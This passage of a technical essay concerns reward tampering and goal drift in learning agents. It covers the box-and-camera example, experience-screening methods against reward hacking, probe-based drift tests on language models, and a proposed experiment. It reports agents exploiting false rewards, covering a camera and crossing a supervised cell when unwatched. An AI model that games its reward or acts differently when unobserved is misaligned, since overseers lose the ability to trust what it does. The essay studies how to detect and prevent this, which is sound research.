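This demonstration uses only a tiny, fixed set of states. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend the theorem to an agent that acts more than once, and how much it matters if the two forecasts agree only approximately. They also list ontology identification as an unsolved problem.

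### The consistency condition when V splits

In the box example, suppose that a refinement has split $V$, and that the agent now gives a probability of 0.90 to the candidate that utility equals $B$ and 0.10 to the candidate that it equals $C$. If the agent holds up a sheet of paper that reads 1 while the box displays 0, it is certain to observe a reward of 1. But only the second candidate gives this state a value of 1, so the probability that the state is worth 1 is 0.10. The condition forbids holding up the sheet because these two probabilities differ.

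It also forbids every other action that the agent expects to make $B$ and $C$ differ, for the same reason. So the agent will never run the experiment that would refute the box, and as long as the two numbers agree, no reward can move it from 0.90. Splitting doesn't hurt the agent either, because, by the theorem, it averages over its candidates. This is the behaviour one would want from an agent that learns its goal from reward.

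This stops working if a scrap of paper accidentally blows across the lens and the agent observes a reward of 1 while the box displays 0. Candidate $B$ assigned this observation probability 0, so the agent rules out $B$ and gives $C$ a probability of 1. From then on, the agent's two forecasts always agree, and holding up sheets of paper is consistency preserving. The theorem still holds, but the utility function it protects is now the number the camera reads.

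Everitt and Hutter's assumptions exclude this case. They assume that the reward is accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it, which is reasonable for most sensors most of the time. They acknowledge that their result does not prevent accidental tampering or tampering by other people. They note that a candidate utility function that equates utility with observed reward will fit the evidence whether or not anyone has tampered with the reward, and they hope that such candidates may start with too little weight to matter. If Cohen is right about richer models, this becomes less likely as the agent learns more about its own hardware.

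One could exclude these candidates. Everitt and Hutter show that if no candidate depends on the sensor's condition, the agent has no incentive to tamper with the sensor as an end in itself. But someone would have to specify which parts of the agent's world model represent the sensor, and do it again whenever the model changed. The agent would also need to allow for some noise, or the first faulty reading would rule out every candidate.

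### Screening new experience

A recent method blocks refitting at an earlier point, by controlling which experiences the agent learns from. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) describe the 2016 design as being for agents with hand-specified utility functions, and adapt its idea to ordinary reinforcement learners.

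Their agent learns to predict the reward of each action and the long-term value of each situation. When a reward differs enough from its prediction, the agent makes two copies of itself. One trains for a while on the stored experience plus the new item, and the other trains on the stored experience alone. The agent then scores both copies' behaviour by its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the new item if the copy that learned from it scores lower. In the example of the box, a scrap of paper on the lens would produce a surprising reward. A copy that learned from it might start to cover the camera, which the agent would score badly, so it would discard the item.

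Opryshko and colleagues tested this on four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, all with a way to get reward without doing the task. The ordinary learners exploited it. The screened learners never saw the true reward but ended up performing about as well as learners trained on it. With screening, training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

The agent first needs some experience with accurate rewards. Without any, it exploited the false reward just as the ordinary learner did, though in one grid world 300 steps of training in a safe version were enough. Screening preserves whichever hypothesis about the box the agent has when screening starts, so if the first estimates already favour the wrong one, it will preserve the mistake.

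One of the grid worlds closely resembles the splitting of $V$. The shortest path to a goal crosses a cell where a supervisor punishes the agent. In the safe version the supervisor is always there, so "this cell is bad" and "this cell is bad when the supervisor is watching" fit the agent's experience equally well. In the full version the supervisor is present only half the time. The agent had learned to penalise the cell in every case, and it rejected experiences that would have taught it to cross when unsupervised. When Opryshko and colleagues stopped screening experiences and just froze the agent's reward predictions, the agent began to cheat in this world. Freezing worked as well as the true reward in five of the seven tasks but failed where the predictions contained errors.

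Comparing the agent before and after each training step did not reliably prevent cheating. The agent's behaviour changed only once its estimates had begun to favour the new behaviour, and by then the estimates used for scoring favoured it too. A reward hypothesis that moves from $B$ to $C$ in small steps could pass this check at every step.

The screening also relies on the world model. In another grid world, the agent waters tomatoes, and a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only when Opryshko and colleagues gave the agent a scoring model that tracked the real tomatoes. They compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they are. None of the tasks replaces the set of states the agent uses to describe its world, so the experiments don't show whether its estimates would still rank the two copies correctly after such a change.

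## Testing for drift in trained systems

If an agent's reward hypothesis changes from the number on the box, $B$, to the number the camera records, $C$, the change may leave traces in the agent's network. Researchers can look for these traces with a weighted-sum readout, usually called a probe. A few hundred examples with known answers are often enough to fit one.

### The drift test

Suppose again that both numbers are 0 or 1, and that the two values are equally common. The test has five steps:

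1. Collect cases with known values of $B$ and $C$, including many where the two differ.
2. Fit a readout for $B$ to the network's features, and check on fresh cases that it reports $B$ even when the camera is wrong.
3. Freeze the readout.
4. Let the network change through training, fine-tuning or a long conversation.
5. Apply the frozen readout to the changed network. Score it against $B$, once on the cases where the numbers agree and once on the cases where they differ.

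Cases where the camera's number differs from the actual number have to be scored separately because they are usually rare. If a sheet of paper covers the lens in 10 cases out of 1,000, a readout that has switched to the camera's number still gets 99% of all cases right.

| After the change, the readout | Score where $B=C$ | Score where $B\neq C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Fails at random | Near 50% | Near 50% |
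| Follows the signal | Near 100% | Near 0% |
| Reverses | Near 0% | Near 0% |

If the readout holds, the network still carries information about the box in much the same form. Random failure is harder to interpret, because the information may have moved to other features or disappeared. If a new readout fitted to the changed network works, the information has only moved. If that fails too, the network may have lost the information, or may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. A reversal happened in Everitt and colleagues' example, where the model swapped the positions of its two numbers. If the readout follows the signal, the features that used to track the box now track the camera, which is the worrying result for anchoring.

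If the experimenter skips the check in step 2 and fits the readout only on ordinary cases, a score near 0% at the end could mean that the readout had tracked the camera's number all along.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a similar procedure for language models but omits the cases where target and signal differ. It fits probes to 1,600 statements from four datasets and keeps only the probes with an AUC of at least 0.95. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) After checking that the probes generalise, it applies them unchanged to fine-tuned copies of the model.

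### Features during training

The largest changes in a network happen early in its first training run. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed features through seven checkpoints of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. At each checkpoint they fitted a new sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites the model's activations as a handful of active features out of many thousands. They then matched features across checkpoints when they responded to the same text.

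About 50 features in each model were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. Of these, 73% in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one already existed after 1,000 steps, about 1% of training. By then the features responded to nearly the same text as they would at the end, but their directions (the activation patterns that represent them) had barely begun to stabilize. When Stecher and colleagues put the early directions back into the finished small model, its prediction error rose by 0.96 nats (a standard unit for such errors), slightly more than the 0.90 rise from removing the features.

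A feature can keep its meaning while its direction changes, and a readout frozen early in training would then fail even though the network still represents the same things. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a similar failure in reverse, where a dictionary of features fitted to the last checkpoint of Pythia-160M did not fit the early checkpoints.

A feature's meaning can also change. According to *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), some features in a Pythia model start by detecting particular words and later detect whole grammatical categories. Stecher and colleagues' matching method would tend to miss this. A feature that starts to respond to very different text no longer matches its earlier version, so the method counts one feature as dead and another as new.

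*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) avoids the matching problem by fitting one autoencoder to all the checkpoints together, so each feature has the same direction in every checkpoint. However, the meaning of that direction may still change. The method also isn't a drift test, because the fit already includes the later checkpoints.

### Fine-tuning

Probes seem to last much better once a model has finished its first training run. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of the same base model and to a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model.

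The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed only by −0.011 to +0.027. This is partly because a probe detects only movement along its own direction, so under simple assumptions it keeps $\cos 30^\circ\approx 87\%$ of the separation between the two groups after a 30° rotation. On the fine-tuned reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than this rule predicts. Measuring the rotation is therefore a poor substitute for running the frozen probe.

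These data come close to a full drift test, with harm as the target and alarming words as its usual signal. The training prompts included pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words alone did not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. On a second set of prompts, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% when applied to the reasoning models.

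It seems more likely that scores rose for both harmful and harmless requests, so that more of them crossed a fixed threshold, than that the probes drifted toward the signal. If the probes had started to follow the alarming words more closely, they should have become worse at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, but the AUC on this second set changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. A drift test should therefore report rankings as well as yes-or-no answers.

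Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared two concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on the base model to detect whether a statement is true also worked well on the chat model. Across six datasets, its accuracy there ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of a probe trained on the chat model itself.

The direction for refusing a request did not carry over from the base model to the chat model. Removing the chat model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Fine-tuning had taught the model when to refuse, but there was little reason to expect it to change what counts as true. The evidence covers only two concepts, but it suggests that a representation is most likely to change when training acts on it directly. If so, a concept that an agent uses to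 predict reward may be less stable than an ordinary fact about the world.

The same fine-tuning can also look like a small or large change depending on what is measured. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of a text before and after fine-tuning. The probes transferred with little loss when they read features at the text itself, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the cosine similarity of a model's raw activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96 (1 means the same direction), while that of the sparse features computed from them fell as low as 0.557.

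Little of this evidence concerns reinforcement learning. Tsatsos excluded checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. Such a small change is a very easy test of whether a probe keeps working.

### Long conversations

A readout can also fail while the network's weights stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a probe on the model to separate the factual answers from the others. They then put a conversation before the questions and applied the probe again.

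In the first conversation, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers. The probe's scores reversed too, so false answers looked factual. The researchers suggest that the probe may have found something like "the answer the model should give here", which in ordinary conversations is also the factual answer. This is a small version of the problem with the box, because two quantities that had always agreed no longer matched, and the probe followed the wrong one.

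They then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, which forced it to tell the two apart. The improved probe still failed in other conversations, including one where the model discussed its own consciousness and one where it played a spiritual being with opinions on chakras. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions on the conversation's topic reversed. The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

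A science-fiction story on a similar theme had a much weaker effect than a conversation the model had apparently taken part in. When a script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role, which fits these results better than a lasting change of belief does.

No ontology changed in these experiments, since the model learned nothing permanent. But they show that a drift test needs more than one type of disagreement. A readout that works with a loose sheet of paper may still fail with a glued one, and one that works at the start of an agent's task may fail an hour later.

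### Whether separate networks converge

An agent that replaces its world model is in some ways like a second agent that learns about the same world from scratch. If separately trained networks form similar representations, a new model is more likely to contain something that matches the old reward hypothesis. The theory of natural latents gives reason to hope for such a match. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

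Part of the evidence that networks' representations converge depends on how researchers measured similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks can score higher by chance. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, which makes a high score by chance more likely when researchers report only the best match, as they often do.

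To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples so that each network's response to one picture or sentence was paired with the other network's response to a different one. They then measured how far the real similarity exceeded the shuffled one. After the correction, the growing similarity in overall geometry largely disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which examples are close neighbours. For this second measure, the expected overlap by chance is only

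$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $k$ is how many neighbours one counts for each. With 10 neighbours among 1,001 examples, that is 1%.

Researchers dispute the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it can remove the trend in overall geometry because of how it treats the best match over many layers, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to.

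Most of this work concerns models of images and text. An exception is *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks to predict what a simulated scene will look like after an action. The networks received their images through different fixed encoders, and the tasks included mazes, pushing a block and moving a rope. Over ten passes through the data, networks using the SigLIP or MAE encoder became more similar to a reference network in most tasks, but those using ResNet, an older type of encoder, did not.

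Li and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture. But the ResNet model was also much worse at the tasks. It succeeded at pushing the block 26% of the time, compared with 68% to 90% for the others, so the effect of architecture is hard to separate from that of ability. The training objective contained no reward, so the study doesn't show whether reward hypotheses converge.

Even complete convergence on ordinary data would not settle what a representation is about, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds. A convergence study could distinguish a network that represents $B$ from one that represents $C$ only if its data included days with a sheet of paper.

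### When the readout is the reward

Some researchers now use readouts to produce the reward itself. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to make fewer false claims. One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's answers and estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks doubtful, the model has to keep it, retract it or correct it. Further probes score the retraction or correction, and the reward is that score multiplied by ratings for relevance and legibility. The researchers fitted the probes to labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web to check claims.

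The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The trained model's own answers accounted for 10 points of this reduction. Inserting retractions and corrections as the model wrote accounted for the other 48, of which 35 came from making the rest of the answer more careful and 13 from the claims that the retractions and corrections resolved. The full reduction also relied on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each repair.

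The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, which read the text that the model in training had produced. Training could therefore change the model's features without changing the reward function. After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues tested whether the copy was still needed by running the probes on the trained model's own features to choose among its repairs. The success rate was almost the same as with the copy, so the probes still worked on the trained model's features.

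The study did not include a test in which the target (true claims) and the signal (Gemini's labels) differ. The probes learned from Gemini's labels, and Gemini also scored the final results using much the same procedure. Prasad and colleagues checked many of Gemini's judgements by hand, but a model that had learned "claims Gemini accepts" would score as well as one that had learned "true claims". A drift test would need claims that Gemini gets wrong.

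A frozen copy keeps the reward function fixed by keeping the old ontology with it. In the box example, a copy made before the agent knew about cameras would still treat a sheet reading 1 as a high number, whatever the agent had learned since.

Other methods use a readout only to support training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) fits a probe to a model's internal states to predict the average score that an automatic checker will give its answers. The checker still supplies the reward, and the prediction serves as a baseline so that training reinforces answers that score better than expected.

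### How Dreamer and MuZero keep up

Agents that plan with learned models already have to predict reward from features that keep changing. Two well-known designs are Dreamer, which Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, and DeepMind's MuZero. Both turn observations into a latent state $z_t$, a list of numbers that summarises the situation, and learn how actions change it. They also learn a function $\hat r$ that predicts reward. (In MuZero, this is part of the function that predicts the next latent state.) The agent can use these predictions to compare actions without trying them.

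During training, the agent repeatedly draws on stored experience, computes latent states with its current network and adjusts the network and the reward predictor together. In simplified form, part of what it minimises is

$$\sum_t\big(\hat r(z_t)-r_t\big)^2$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that the agent actually received. If two features swap places, the predictions become wrong and the next rounds of training correct them. This solves the practical problem of a readout that no longer fits its network.

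However, the correction is always towards received reward, which comes through the reward channel. If the stored experience includes days with a sheet of paper, the predictor learns to follow $C$, as in the earlier calculation about refitting old data. If it includes only clear days, this sum favours neither number, and the prediction on the first day with a sheet will depend on details of the network that nobody chose for this purpose.

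The two designs may also differ in what their latent states store about the box. Dreamer usually trains its latent state to reconstruct observations as well as to predict reward. If the agent has a cable to the box's memory, the state has to include $B$ to reproduce the cable's readings. MuZero trains its latent state only to predict reward, the value of a situation and which actions to choose. Once reward follows $C$, these predictions may not require $B$, so the latent state may not keep it. A drift test could then show random failure, and a new readout would not repair it.

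### From a drifting readout to a drifting goal

All these tests measure a readout that an experimenter chose, but anchoring concerns the hypothesis that guides the agent. If a network swaps two features and its planner adjusts to the swap, a frozen readout fails even though the agent behaves as before. Conversely, if a network represents both $B$ and $C$, a readout for $B$ can stay accurate while the agent switches from pursuing the box to pursuing the camera. To detect this switch, an experimenter also has to observe which one the agent chooses.

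None of these studies tracks an explicit reward hypothesis as the agent's ontology changes. Lampinen and colleagues' model had no stated hypothesis about reward. Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader, but not the concepts those beliefs used. Opryshko and colleagues' tasks did not change the agent's set of states.

A small simulation could do it. The agent would live in a room with a box that displays 0 or 1, a camera and a cable to the box's memory. It could work to raise the number on the box or hold a sheet in front of the camera. Its world model would start with a single variable $V$, from which it has to predict both the camera and the cable, and a separate line in its program would state the hypothesis that reward equals $V$. The experiment would have four stages:

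1. *Identical.* No sheets appear, so $B=C$ in every round. The agent learns to predict its observations and receives reward through the camera.
2. *Separated, without reward.* The experimenter turns off the reward, introduces sheets of paper and gives the model a second variable. The agent learns to predict the camera and the cable separately, then extends its reward hypothesis to the two new variables.
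3. *Choice.* Still without reward, the agent chooses between a plan that raises only $B$ and a plan that raises only $C$. The experimenter also applies a frozen readout for $V$ to cases where the two differ.
4. *Reward restored.* Reward comes through the camera again, and the experimenter counts the rounds until the agent changes its choice, if it does.

As in the earlier test on a copy of the agent, the reward stays off from the split until the agent has chosen, so the agent cannot refit its hypothesis to the camera. The experimenter could compare ways of extending the hypothesis, such as using de Blanc's translation map, using a written description of the target, or keeping the old weights. The experimenter could also check that the agent still ranks ordinary outcomes as it did before, since that is the first test for anchoring.

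The readout and the choice together give four possible results:

| | Agent raises $B$ | Agent raises $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen readout reports $B$ | Neither has moved to the signal | Only the goal has moved |
| Frozen readout reports $C$ | Only the readout has moved | Both have moved |

The table assumes that $V$ was about the box. The experimenter can check this by showing the first model a few sheets before it learns from them. If the model treats the camera's reading as a mistake, $V$ behaved like $B$. Repeating the experiment without the cable would show what happens when the old model gives no reason to prefer the box.

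Two comparison agents would make the results easier to trust. One would be programmed with the hypothesis "reward equals $C$" for the second stage and should always choose the camera. The other would train for equally long without any sheets, to show how much the extra training changes on its own. The experimenter should also repeat each version with different random starting weights. If the choice were arbitrary, about half the runs would favour the box, and the chance that at least 15 out of 20 would do so is about 2%.

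Such an agent has a reward hypothesis because its designers gave it one, so the experiment couldn't show that large models have reward hypotheses. A version for language models could build on the invented documents that Højmark and colleagues used. One set would teach the model that its grader rewards a high number on a certain display. A later set, with no mention of reward, would explain that the number on the display can differ from the number in the file the grader reads. The model would then get a task in which it could raise either number but not both.
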